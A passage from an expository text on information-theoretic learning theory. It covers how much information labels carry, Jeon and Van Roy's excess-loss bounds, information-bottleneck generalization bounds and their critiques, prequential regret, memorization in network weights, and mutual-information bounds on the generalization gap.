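Even correct labels rarely carry a full bit each once the sample is large. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rule is an unknown threshold above which the label is 1. The first label carries 0.72 bits about the threshold on average. After n labels, the threshold must lie in the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The next label adds information only if its input falls in this gap, and it carries 1.44/(n + 2) bits on average. A thousand labels together carry 9.4 bits, less than 1% of the 1,000-bit maximum. If the learner could choose the inputs, it could always pick the middle of the gap, and every label would carry 1 bit.

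Jeon and Van Roy prove that, for independent examples, the average information from the next one never increases as the sample grows. For many rules there is also a simple law for the total. Suppose a rule has d adjustable parameters, and the label probabilities change smoothly with them. As n grows, the remaining uncertainty about each parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Narrowing one parameter by a factor of √n takes ½ log₂ n bits, so apart from a term that does not depend on n,

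I(θ;S) ≈ (d/2) log₂ n.

Quadrupling the sample therefore adds about d bits, regardless of its original size. After n examples, the next one adds roughly 0.72 d/n bits. With 100 parameters, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 166 bits, and the next 90,000 examples add only another 166. The threshold rule gains log₂ n bits instead of half that, because its labels switch abruptly, but its gain per example shrinks in the same way.

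Jeon and Van Roy prove upper and lower bounds with this logarithmic growth for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns such a sum into the probability of one of two classes, they prove the upper bound

I(θ;S) ≤ (d/2)(1 + ln(1 + n/(4d))) nats.

The table gives this bound in bits for d = 100.

| Labels | Limit from the label count, bits | Limit for logistic regression, bits | The same per label |
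|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 163 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 307 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 471 | 0.0047 |

The two limits are nearly the same for 100 labels, but 100,000 labels carry less than 0.5% of the information their number would allow. The label count is therefore most useful as a limit for small samples and complicated rules.

### From bits to prediction error

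The last column of the table also limits the loss of an ideal learner. Suppose the learner has to predict each label before receiving it, and we measure its excess loss, meaning how much higher its cross-entropy loss is than that of someone who knows the rule. For the best possible learner, the expected excess loss on the next label is exactly the information that this label will provide about the rule. Adding up over the whole sample, Jeon and Van Roy obtain

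average excess loss = I(θ;S)/n.

An ideal learner's total excess loss therefore equals the number of bits it gains about the rule. In the example with 2²⁰ candidates, this total never exceeds 20 bits, so the average over 1,000 labels is at most 0.02 bits per label. Because the learner's predictions never get worse on average, its average excess loss on the next label is also at most 0.02 bits.

This result assumes that the learner knows the prior distribution of θ, and it averages the loss over that prior. A related theorem covers the worst case over rules instead. Under mild conditions, the lowest excess loss that a learner can guarantee for every rule is the largest value of I(θ;S) under any prior, divided by n.

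A rule with continuous parameters can have infinite entropy, so a limit of H(θ)/n would be useless. But a learner does not need infinitely precise parameters. Let H_ε be the smallest number of bits about the rule that is enough to predict with an average excess loss of at most ε. (This ε is a tolerance for error and has nothing to do with privacy.) Jeon and Van Roy prove that, for every ε,

min{H_ε/n, ε} ≤ average excess loss ≤ H_ε/n + ε.

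The upper limit holds because the learner needs at most H_ε bits to acquire an approximate rule, and then at most ε more per label because the rule is only approximate. The lower limit holds because a learner with fewer than H_ε bits cannot yet predict to within ε.

### Deep networks as the unknown rule

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning* (2022), Jeon and Van Roy first applied this approach to rules that are themselves deep networks. They consider examples made by feeding random inputs to a ReLU network with randomly drawn weights and adding Gaussian noise to its output, which is a number rather than a class. They ask how many of these examples a learner needs if it knows the network's shape and the distribution of its weights, but not the weights themselves.

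The 2024 version gives an explicit answer for a network with L layers and P weights, and noise of variance σ²:

average excess loss ≤ (P/2n)(1 + ln(1 + 2Ln/(σ²P))) nats.

Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of weights. Earlier bounds grew with the number of weights times the number of layers. Those bounds hold for the worst possible weights, for which a small error in an early layer can grow at every later one. The new bound is lower because it assumes randomly drawn weights of a given size, for which errors do not grow this way on average.

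The bound is still useful only with a lot of data. With ten layers and σ² = 1, it is 2.9 bits at one example per weight and 0.06 bits at a hundred. A learner that ignored the data would have an excess loss of at most 0.5 bits, and the bound falls below that only at about nine examples per weight. Jeon and Van Roy acknowledge that the bound cannot explain how networks learn from fewer examples than they have weights.

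Their results for very wide networks address this by assuming more about the weights. In one, the rule is a network with a single hidden layer of infinitely many neurons, but a limited number of them account for most of the output. The number of examples needed then depends on the number of inputs and on how concentrated the output weights are, and it stays finite even with infinitely many weights. For deep networks with a similar restriction, the 2022 paper proves a bound that grows with the square of the depth but only with the logarithm of the width. Widening every layer from 1,000 neurons to a million less than doubles the bound. In these cases, a learner needs far fewer bits than the number of weights suggests.

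These theorems describe a perfect Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible rule by its prior probability and its fit to the sample. No practical algorithm can do this for a deep network. The lower bounds also apply to real training, averaged over the assumed prior, because no algorithm can beat the ideal learner. The upper bounds are not guaranteed to hold for stochastic gradient descent, and Jeon and Van Roy left open in 2022 whether practical methods can match them. Their later monograph cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, achieved the predicted rate. Those experiments used data from random networks with one hidden layer, and the experimenters tuned the trained network's width.

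The theory also assumes that the inputs are independent of the rule, so it leaves out any information that real, unlabelled photographs contain about their classes.

Jeon and Van Roy have since extended the framework to learners whose assumptions are wrong. In their setting, an infinitely wide network generates the data, but the learner treats the network as finite. The learner must divide a fixed computing budget between weights and examples. As the budget grows, the best division increases both in proportion to each other, up to logarithmic factors. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same relationship in experiments with language models in 2022.

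## How sample size limits the input detail a representation can use

A hidden layer can keep almost every detail of a picture without any labelled examples, as a random invertible layer does. Using a detail to predict the label is harder, because the network must learn what the detail implies about the label, and a finite sample contains few examples of any particular detail. The number of labelled examples therefore limits how much detail is worth using for prediction.

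### Cells and the examples in them

Suppose a representation sorts inputs into cells and outputs only the number of the cell. A classifier then predicts the label from the class frequencies of the training examples in each cell. More cells keep more detail, but each one contains fewer examples, and small groups are often unbalanced by chance. If a cell holds five examples, at least three of them will be cats or at least three will be dogs, even if the two are equally common there. Accidents like this make cells look more informative than they are. On average, the information about the label that one calculates from the sample's frequencies is too high by roughly

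(cells − 1)(classes − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

The formula follows from a similar one for entropy. Entropy calculated from n examples is too low by about (v − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits if the variable has v possible values. Mutual information equals H(T) + H(Y) − H(T,Y), and the last term has the largest error because the number of possible cell-class pairs is cells × classes. Combining the three errors gives the product above.

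The table applies the formula to 50,000 examples in ten classes, with equally common cells.

| Cells | Detail kept about the input, bits | Examples per cell | Inflation of the label information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3,125 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 7 | 391 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 49 | 0.13 |
| 8,192 | 13 | 6 | 1.06 |

With 8,192 cells, a representation unrelated to the label appears to carry about a third of the label's 3.32 bits. The formula is only an approximation. The exact average for such a representation is about 1.13 bits, and the inflation is smaller if most classes never occur in a given cell. The formula also fails when there are more cells than examples. If every training picture has its own cell, the calculated information is always 3.32 bits, regardless of what the cells mean.

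Splitting cells can never lower the calculated information, because the data processing inequality also holds for the sample's own frequencies. An increase is therefore weak evidence that the extra detail helps. The sample supports going from 1,024 cells to 8,192 only if the calculated information rises by more than about 0.93 bits. In 2004, Susanne Still and William Bialek used a correction for this bias to limit how many clusters a dataset should be divided into. The corrected information falls when further splits no longer separate the classes.

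Too many cells also make predictions on new inputs worse. Each of the 1,024 cells has 9 adjustable class frequencies, which gives 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 parameters. An ideal learner's excess loss is roughly 0.72 bits times the number of parameters, divided by n. Here that is 0.13 bits per prediction, the same as the inflation.

This calculation assumes that examples in one cell give no information about other cells. The later layers of a network usually cannot label each cell independently. A layer of 100 on/off neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, but a linear classifier that sorts these outputs into ten classes has only 909 adjustable parameters. With 50,000 examples, such a classifier can work well even though almost no two pictures share a cell. The sample size limits how many independent things the classifier can learn, and it limits the number of cells only if the classifier has to learn each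 cell separately.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

Subtracting the average inflation does not give a guarantee, because a particular sample can be unusually misleading. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, proved bounds that hold for most samples. Suppose someone fixes a representation with k cells before looking at the sample, and there are c classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calculated value of I(T;Y) then differs from the true one by at most

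(3k + 2) ln n · √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + ((c + 1)(k + 1) − 4)/n nats.

The first term covers chance variation. Replacing one example changes the calculated information by at most (3k + 2) ln n / n, so the result is rarely far from its average. The second term covers the average bias. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so it is the same for small and large images.

The bound is weak for realistic numbers of cells. With 50,000 examples, ten classes and δ = 0.05, it is 0.83 bits for two cells and 3.3 bits for ten, which is about the label's entire entropy. The average inflation for ten cells is only 0.001 bits. Much of the difference arises because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution and for all but 5% of samples.

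In practice, training uses the sample to choose the representation as well. Shamir and colleagues cover this case with a bound that holds for all representations at once, but it grows roughly with

√(k · |X| / n),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. This can be useful in text analysis, where the input might be one word from a vocabulary of several thousand. Black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so no sample is large enough.

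In another version of the bound, I(X;T) largely determines the error, which gives some support for using it as a penalty on complexity. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) points out that the main constant in this version is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input. The bound is small only when the sample is so large that even the rarest input probably occurs in it several times, which leaves hardly any new inputs to generalize to.

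Tishby and Zaslavsky drew a much stronger conclusion from these results. They simplified the bound to

I(T;Y) ≤ (calculated information) + O(k · c/√n),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times", and then replaced the number of cells k with 2^I(X;T). More detail raises the calculated information, but it also raises the error term. The information about the label that one can guarantee is therefore greatest at some intermediate level of detail, and this level increases with the sample size. Each extra bit of detail doubles the error term, so compensating for it takes four times as many examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that hidden layers must compress their inputs in order to generalize.

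That conclusion does not follow from an upper bound, because the error may be small even when the bound is large. The simplified formula also leaves out the number of possible inputs, which is correct only if the representation is fixed in advance.

Invertible networks are direct evidence that a classifier can perform well without discarding input detail in its layers. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, discusses an invertible design by Jacobsen and colleagues that retained all the information about its input through its layers and still matched the best classifiers of its time. Shwartz-Ziv hypothesizes that such networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant detail, so that the final classification step can ignore the irrelevant part. If so, the prediction uses only the detail that the labels have shown to be useful, even though the layers retain all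 of it.

The detail a layer keeps about the input can still depend on the amount of training data. Shwartz-Ziv trained networks with six hidden layers on between 3% and 85% of a dataset. The first layers' information about the input hardly changed, since even random weights preserve most of it, but the middle layers kept more as the training set grew. This fits the idea that a larger sample justifies more detail. However, the estimates came from binning the layers' outputs, so they partly reflect how those outputs were spread over the bins.

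### Is one bit worth twice the data?

A different bound, known as the input-compression bound, puts an attractive price on detail. Suppose there are two classes and k cells. There are 2^k ways to assign a class to every cell, so the classifier amounts to a choice from 2^k candidates. For a list of N candidate classifiers, a standard theorem limits the generalization gap in the error rate to √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing k with 2^I(X;T), and rounding ln 2 up to 1, gives

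gap ≤ √((2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 percentage points for 10 bits of detail and 29 for 13 bits. Keeping it at 10 points with 11 bits would take 100,000 examples. As Shwartz-Ziv puts it, compressing the representation by M bits is equivalent to having 2^M times as many training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, call the formula a conjecture because its proof was incomplete.

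Replacing k with 2^I(X;T) is the weak step, because entropy is an average and a variable with low entropy can have a vast number of rare values. In an example from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, one input occurs 99% of the time and the other 1% is spread evenly over many rare inputs. If the entropy is 1 bit, there are about 2⁹² rare inputs. Suppose each of them has an arbitrary label. Guessing on every rare input gives an error rate of 0.5%, and halving that rate requires the labels of about half the rare inputs. Yet the conjecture implies that data with 1 bit of entropy should be about as easy to learn as two cells.

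Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a corrected bound for two classes. If the input has entropy H(X), the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ (2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The same bound applies to a fixed representation if we treat T as the input. The important difference from the conjecture is that the exponent is divided by ε. For a gap of at most 10 percentage points, one bit less entropy lowers the main term by a factor of 2⁶⁰ instead of 2. The bound also gives an impractically large number of examples, more than 2⁶⁶ for a single bit of entropy. A better proof could not remove the dependence on ε, because some distributions require at least 2^((H(X)−1)/ε) examples.

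Tishby had argued that real pictures avoid this problem. A picture consists of many patches, and by a theorem of information theory, nearly all long sequences of this kind have about the same probability, which would leave about 2^H(X) pictures to consider. But the theorem applies in the limit as entropy grows, while the bound is useful only if the entropy is below about 30 bits. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues consider an input of 2³⁰ independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. Its entropy is 31 bits, yet the input with no ones occurs 37% of the time. Another 26% of inputs contain two or more ones, and each of these is at least about a billion times rarer than any input with a single one. Low entropy alone therefore does not justify the doubling rule, which is reasonable when cells are about equally common.

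Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that appears to make detail far cheaper. For a fixed encoder, their limit on the gap grows roughly as

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n),

where I(X;T|Y) is the information the representation carries about the input beyond what the label provides. Here the required sample is proportional to the number of bits, not to 2 raised to that number. The formula leaves out factors that stay bounded as n goes to infinity, and these can matter a great deal for a real sample.

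If inputs fall into about a million equally common cells (2²⁰), half of them with each label in no particular pattern, a lookup table built from 10,000 training examples makes no errors on the sample but is wrong on nearly half of all new inputs. I(X;T|Y) is 19 bits, so the formula without the omitted factors would give a gap of about 4 percentage points, which means those factors must be large here. A classifier that has to learn every cell separately still needs a number of examples comparable to the number of cells.

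### An encoder that memorises the sample

A more serious limitation is that all the bounds that depend only on I(X;T) assume the encoder does not depend on the labelled sample, whereas normal training uses that sample to adjust all the layers together.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe a simple encoder for two equally common classes that is perfect by the standard of the information bottleneck on the training sample but may do no better than guessing on new inputs. The encoder stores the training labels and outputs the correct one for each training input. For any other input, it outputs 0 or 1 by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the sum of the pixel values is odd. The representation is a single bit, so it carries at most 1 bit about the input, and on the training sample it carries the full 1 bit about the label.

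For 50,000 examples, the input-compression formula would limit the gap between training and test accuracy to less than 1 percentage point, but the true gap can be 50 points. The formula fails in such cases because the encoder has stored the training labels, and I(X;T) measures only what a fixed encoder's output reveals about an input.

The bounds remain valid if the encoder is trained separately. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning compressed features without labels. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention training the early layers on a large public dataset such as ImageNet and using the smaller labelled sample only for the last few layers. In both cases, the encoder cannot store the sample's labels because it was trained without them.

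### Adding the encoder's dependence on the sample

For ordinary training, Kawaguchi and colleagues add a second term. If φ is the encoder up to a given layer and S is the training sample, the main quantity in their bound is

I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S).

I(φ;S) measures how much information the encoder contains about its training sample. If the labels in the memorising example are set by fair coin tosses, I(φ;S) is at least 50,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, that is at least 1 bit per example, which is too much for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

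The theorem allows us to use whichever layer gives the smallest bound. Deeper layers keep less information about the input, but their encoders include more trained weights and so can contain more information about the training sample. The layer with the smallest bound can therefore be in the middle of the network.

To test the combination, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes while holding the estimated I(X;T) about constant. The linear correlation between I(X;T|Y) and the generalization gap was 0.38, and adding the encoder term raised it only to 0.41. They then trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and took the smallest value of each measure over the layers. The sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.84 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.71 for I(X;T|Y) alone. How they combined values across layers mattered at least as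 much as the extra term. A variant of the sum had a correlation of 0.85 when they took the smallest value, but 0.28 when they averaged over layers.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, doubt that the theorem supports the simple formula. They raise three problems:

- I(φ;S) need not stay bounded as the sample grows, since a larger sample can leave more information in the encoder.
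- One of the omitted terms contains H(T|X,Y) and H(φ|S). Adding these to the two mutual informations turns them into the entropies H(T|Y) and H(φ). Randomness in training can make I(φ;S) small, but it does not make H(φ) small.
- Another omitted factor may grow as fast as 2^H(T|Y), which would bring back the exponential price of detail.

The third problem arises in the example with a million cells, where some omitted factor must be large. The second problem is serious for real networks because H(φ) includes the effects of the random starting weights, which don't depend on the sample.

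Sefidgaran and colleagues also object to I(X;T) itself. Renaming the values of T one-to-one leaves I(X;T) unchanged, so it can be the same for a representation with simple boundaries between classes and one with tangled boundaries. Yet a small sample may be enough to learn the simple boundaries but not the tangled ones.

Their alternative is to pool the training sample with an equally large test sample and measure how many nats it takes to describe the representations of both. The code has to treat all examples of a class alike, so it cannot use the information about which ones were in the training sample. If this description length is D and there are c classes, the expected gap is at most

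2√((2D + c + 2)/n).

The memorising encoder does badly on this measure. Its output matches the label for every training example but only about half of the test examples, and recording which ones match takes about 1.6 bits per training example. The bound is then about 3, so it correctly gives no guarantee. Unlike I(X;T), the measure also remains useful for deterministic encoders with continuous outputs.

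### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues connect the information in representations with the length of a description of the weights. Their inequality for the training inputs X*, their representations T* and the encoder φ comes from an exact equation:

I(X*;T*) = I(X*;T*|φ) + I(X*;φ) − I(X*;φ|T*).

The subtracted term is the information about the inputs that the encoder contains and the representations do not, and it is never negative. The middle term, the encoder's dependence on the training inputs, satisfies

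I(X*;φ) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(W) ≤ expected code length of the weights.

The second step holds because the weights determine the encoder, and the last holds because no code can be shorter on average than the entropy. Therefore, if a network has a short description, its encoder cannot contain much information about its training inputs. A list of all the weights is the obvious description, but it is far too long to be useful.

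Yang and colleagues avoid writing out the weights by measuring how many bits it takes to send the training labels as the network learns. Suppose Alice has the labels and Bob does not, but both have the pictures, the untrained network and the exact training procedure. If there are ten classes, Alice sends the first block of labels at log₂ 10 bits each. Both then train the network on that block and use its predictions to encode and decode the next one, so a label to which the network gave probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. They continue until Bob has all the labels. This is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential".

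By the end, Bob can train the same final network as Alice, although she never sent any weights. Yang and colleagues subtract the number of bits the labels would cost under the final network, which is its total training loss. The difference is the prequential regret:

regret = (bits sent while learning) − (bits needed with the final network).

If each label is drawn uniformly at random from ten classes and the final network has memorised them all, the regret is at least 3.32 bits per label. If the network learns a simple rule from the first 1,000 of 50,000 labels and predicts the rest almost perfectly, the regret is at most about 0.07 bits per label, provided its early predictions are no worse than uniform guesses.

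Yang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least I(Y*;W|X*), the information that the weights W carry about the training labels Y* when the inputs X* are known. The condition is that the final network assigns the training labels a probability at least as high as their probability given the inputs and the finished weights.

This condition fails for networks that fit the sample poorly and for networks whose weights nearly identify the labels. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold when many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. That may be rare at full numerical precision, because changing one label usually changes at least the last digits of many weights. Yang and colleagues could not verify the condition directly for real networks.

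They also derive a bound on the test error from the regret. In the version for deterministic training, a pool of examples is split at random into a training set and a test set, and the bound includes a term for the number of possible splits. Because of this term, the bound permits a test error of 100% even if the regret is zero. A classifier can be right on every training example and wrong on every test example only if one particular split is drawn, and the bound excludes only events less likely than that.

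The experiments are the better evidence. Yang and colleagues used the same range of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues to train 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured the regret for these networks and compared it with the earlier measures, calculating the correlations from the networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

| Measure | Linear correlation with gap in loss | Linear correlation with gap in error rate | Rank correlation with gap in loss | Rank correlation with gap in error rate |
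|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T\|Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| I(X;T\|Y), smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| I(S;W), all weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| I(X;T\|Y) + I(φ;S), smallest over layers | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Ninety-nine networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images also gave linear correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length. All three were small and were trained with such strong penalties on large weights that they classified less than a quarter of their training images correctly.

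Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result for I(S;W) to the fact that it is hard to estimate, because doing so requires a probability model of all the weights. Computing the regret requires only the network's predictions, but it takes about six times as much training as one ordinary run.

The high correlations also have a simpler explanation. The network predicts each block of labels before training on it, so each block serves as a small test set. The last block contains about an eighth of the sample, and the network that predicts it has trained on the other seven eighths. The regret therefore includes the loss on new pictures minus the training loss, which is close to the definition of the generalization gap. This makes the regret a practical way to estimate the gap without a separate test set, but the correlation is only weak evidence that short descriptions cause networks to generalize.

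## What the trained weights retain of the training examples

The weights of a trained network can contain far more information than the labels supplied, because training also leaves traces of the inputs in them. If X* stands for all the training inputs and Y* for their labels, the chain rule gives

I(S;W) = I(X*;W) + I(Y*;W|X*).

The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the inputs. The second is the information they contain about the labels once the inputs are known. This second term can't exceed the entropy of the labels, which for CIFAR-10 is at most about 166,000 bits. Label entropy doesn't limit the first term, so the weights can store as much detail about the images as their capacity allows.

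### Memorised labels

If someone knows the rule and every picture determines its label, the labels add nothing to the pictures and the second term is zero. Labelling errors change this. Suppose 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. Each label then has 1.36 bits of entropy even for someone who knows the rule and has the picture. If the trained network disagrees with a fraction r of its training labels, Fano's inequality gives

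I(Y*;W|X*) ≥ n (1.36 − h(r) − r log₂ 9).

A network that reproduces all 50,000 labels has r = 0, so its weights contain at least 68,000 bits about the labelling errors. If the weights contain none of this information, the network must disagree with at least 20% of the labels.

*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) bases a training method on this connection. A second network predicts, from the picture alone, the gradient that the label would produce, and the classifier trains on these predictions instead of the labels. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, reports that with 80% label noise, ordinary networks memorised the labels even with dropout or a penalty on large weights, while this method prevented memorisation. A large difference between the predicted and actual gradients also helps identify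 mislabelled pictures.

### Reconstructing training pictures

The weights can store details of a picture that no label required. Consider a neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is a number times the picture itself. Plain gradient descent therefore adds multiples of the training pictures to the weights, and the neuron ends up with

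w = (starting weights) + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n,

where the coefficients depend on the labels and on the course of training. If the sample is a single picture, the change in the weights is a scaled copy of it.

With a larger sample, each neuron contains a different mixture of the training pictures, and an outsider doesn't know the coefficients. But the outsider can search for pictures and coefficients that together reproduce the weights. Researchers have used roughly this method to recover recognisable training pictures from small networks trained to sort a few hundred pictures into two classes. Five hundred such labels carry at most 500 bits, about 2% of the size of one uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture, so the detail in the reconstructions can't have come from the labels. By the data processing inequality for X* → W → reconstruction, that detail must have been in the weights, apart from what anyone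 could guess about a typical photograph. The method works best for small samples, and it mainly recovers pictures close to the boundary between the classes, because these have the most influence on the final weights.

Some training examples influence the trained network more than others. Harutyunyan measured how much each training picture changes a network's predictions when the other training pictures stay the same. In a dataset of pets and deer with fewer cats than dogs, the cat pictures were more informative on average.

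### From information to the generalization gap

Xu and Raginsky proved that a network can have a wide generalization gap only if its weights contain a lot of information about the sample. Their proof compares the trained weights paired with their own sample and the same weights paired with an unrelated sample. For any weights w and sample s, let

g(s,w) = (expected loss of w on new data) − (average loss of w on s).

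For a network and its own training sample, the average of g is the expected generalization gap. For an unrelated sample the average is zero, and large values are rare because the losses on n independent examples largely average out. The mutual information I(S;W) is the divergence between these two situations, and a standard inequality for divergences (due to Donsker and Varadhan) says that for every number λ,

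I(S;W) ≥ λ · gap − ln E[e^(λg)],

where E averages over weights and unrelated samples. Suppose the loss on one example is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large deviations are no more likely than for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. Then the last term is at most λ²σ²/(2n). Choosing λ = n · gap/σ² gives the strongest result, I(S;W) ≥ n · gap²/(2σ²), and therefore

gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n),

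with I(S;W) in nats. A loss that always lies between a and b satisfies the condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so σ is ½ for the error rate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit and may not satisfy it.

With 50,000 training examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and test error only if I(S;W), the mutual information between the training set and the weights, is at most 1,000 nats, or 1,443 bits. That is 0.029 bits per example, and the total is about what 45 weights of 32 bits each can store. At 2.9 bits per example, the bound reaches 100 percentage points, the largest gap possible.

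This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the theorem holds for a fixed data distribution and so does not count information about the rule itself. If the rule θ is unknown, the total splits into

I(S;W) = I(θ;W) + I(S;W|θ),

and only the second term, the information about accidental features of the sample, enters the bound. A large second term doesn't necessarily mean a wide gap either. If a developer copies the whole training sample into weights that the network never uses, I(S;W) becomes enormous, but the predictions and the gap stay the same.

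The bound also applies to the average over many samples and training runs, so it constrains any single run less. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) constructs a learning problem and an algorithm whose output contains, on average, only a constant number of bits about the sample. But with probability at least 1/n, the algorithm's error rate on new inputs is at least 50%.

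### When the information is infinite

In deterministic training with continuous weights, I(S;W) is usually infinite, for the same reason that I(X;T) is infinite in a network without noise. Suppose the examples are 10,000 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and training outputs their average. The endless digits of the average contain infinitely many bits about the sample, even though an average is very unlikely to overfit. On a real computer the information is finite, but the weights of an ordinary network can still hold far too many bits for the bound to be useful.

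A little noise solves the problem in this example, where the average varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.01. If training adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, the noisy average retains only half a bit of information about the sample. Xu and Raginsky's ways to limit I(S;W) include rounding the weights, adding noise to them, and adding noise to the data before training. The data processing inequality guarantees that none of these steps can increase the information.

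They also analyse the Gibbs algorithm, which chooses weights w at random with probability proportional to Q(w) e^(−β · training loss), so it favours weights with a low training loss. Q(w) is the preference given to w before training, and β controls how strongly the sample affects the choice. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most β/(2n). A small β keeps the gap small, but the chosen weights then fit the sample poorly. With 2²⁰ equally preferred candidates and 50,000 examples, the best compromise is a β of about 1,180, which gives an expected error rate within 2.4 percentage points of the best candidate's.

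Noise can also be added at every training step. The information in the final weights is at most the sum of what each step adds, given the weights before it. If a step moves the weights by a distance of at most a and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each weight, it adds at most a²/(2s²) nats. With s = 10a, 10,000 steps add at most 50 nats, which for 50,000 examples limits the gap in the error rate to 2.2 percentage points. But in a network with a million weights, the noise at each step moves the weights about 10,000 times as far as the step itself. That much noise would probably ruin the training, but using much less would make the guarantee useless.

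Bassily and colleagues study classifiers that label a number 1 if it exceeds some threshold. They prove that any algorithm, even a randomized one, that always outputs a threshold consistent with its sample must, for some distribution, reveal information about the sample that grows at least in proportion to (log log N)/n². Here N is the number of possible inputs and n is the number of training examples. This bound has no upper limit as N grows, but it grows so slowly that it hardly matters for numbers of ordinary precision. If the algorithm knows the distribution of the inputs, the information need not grow with N.

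### Single examples and pairs of examples

Another solution is to measure the information about one example at a time. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli prove in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) that

gap ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(X_i,Y_i;W)).

This bound is never worse than Xu and Raginsky's, because for independent examples the amounts of information that the weights hold about each example add up to at most I(S;W). In the averaging example they add up to 0.72 bits, although I(S;W) is infinite. Each amount is small because the other 9,999 numbers act as noise when someone tries to infer one number from the average.

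Information about single examples gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Harutyunyan shows that it can limit the average generalization gap but not the average squared gap. The weights may contain no information about any one example even when individual training runs have large positive and negative gaps, because these cancel out in the average.

The information about a single example is still infinite if a weight copies a number from it exactly. A program that sets its threshold at the largest training input labelled 0 does this. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the problem by measuring how well someone could recognise the training examples instead of how well they could describe them. Imagine drawing n pairs of examples and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample. An observer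 receives all 2n examples and the trained weights, and tries to work out the results of the tosses. The conditional mutual information is the number of bits that the weights reveal about the tosses, so it can never exceed n. For losses between 0 and 1,

gap ≤ √(2 · (conditional mutual information)/n),

again in nats.

For the threshold program, the observer learns that the input at the threshold was in the training sample and that any larger inputs labelled 0 were not. Since each input had an even chance of being chosen, this is at most 2 bits of information on average. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 5 percentage points.

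A finite value can still be large. If the weights are the exact average of 10,000 real numbers, only one selection from the 20,000 candidates has that average. An observer who has the candidates can therefore recover all 10,000 coin tosses from the weights, and the bound exceeds 100%.

*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) improves on this by giving the observer only the network's predictions for the 2n examples. The predictions depend on the tosses only through the weights, so by the data processing inequality they can't reveal more about the tosses than the weights do. If the network treats training examples and new ones alike, its predictions reveal little, however many digits the weights have. This makes the bound useful even for deterministic training. Harutyunyan compares the bound with the measured gap for two networks, a small one that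 distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s and a large pretrained one adapted to CIFAR-10. He describes the bounds as nonvacuous, meaning that they rule something out.

### Removing layers from the bound

All these bounds treat the network as a single block. He and colleagues use its layers to tighten the bound for single examples. They compare a training example, together with the weights that it helped to determine, with a fresh example and the same weights. Before the first layer, the divergence between the two situations is exactly I(X_i,Y_i;W). Now pass both inputs through the first layer. The data processing inequality also holds for divergences, so putting two distributions through the same channel can't make them easier to tell apart. If D_k is the divergence after layer k, then

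D₀ ≥ D₁ ≥ … ≥ D_L.

The loss depends only on the last layer's output and the label, so any of these divergences can replace I(X_i,Y_i;W) in the bound, and the last one gives the tightest bound. Differences between training inputs and new inputs no longer count once a layer has removed them. If every layer is one-to-one, all the divergences are equal and the bound does not improve.

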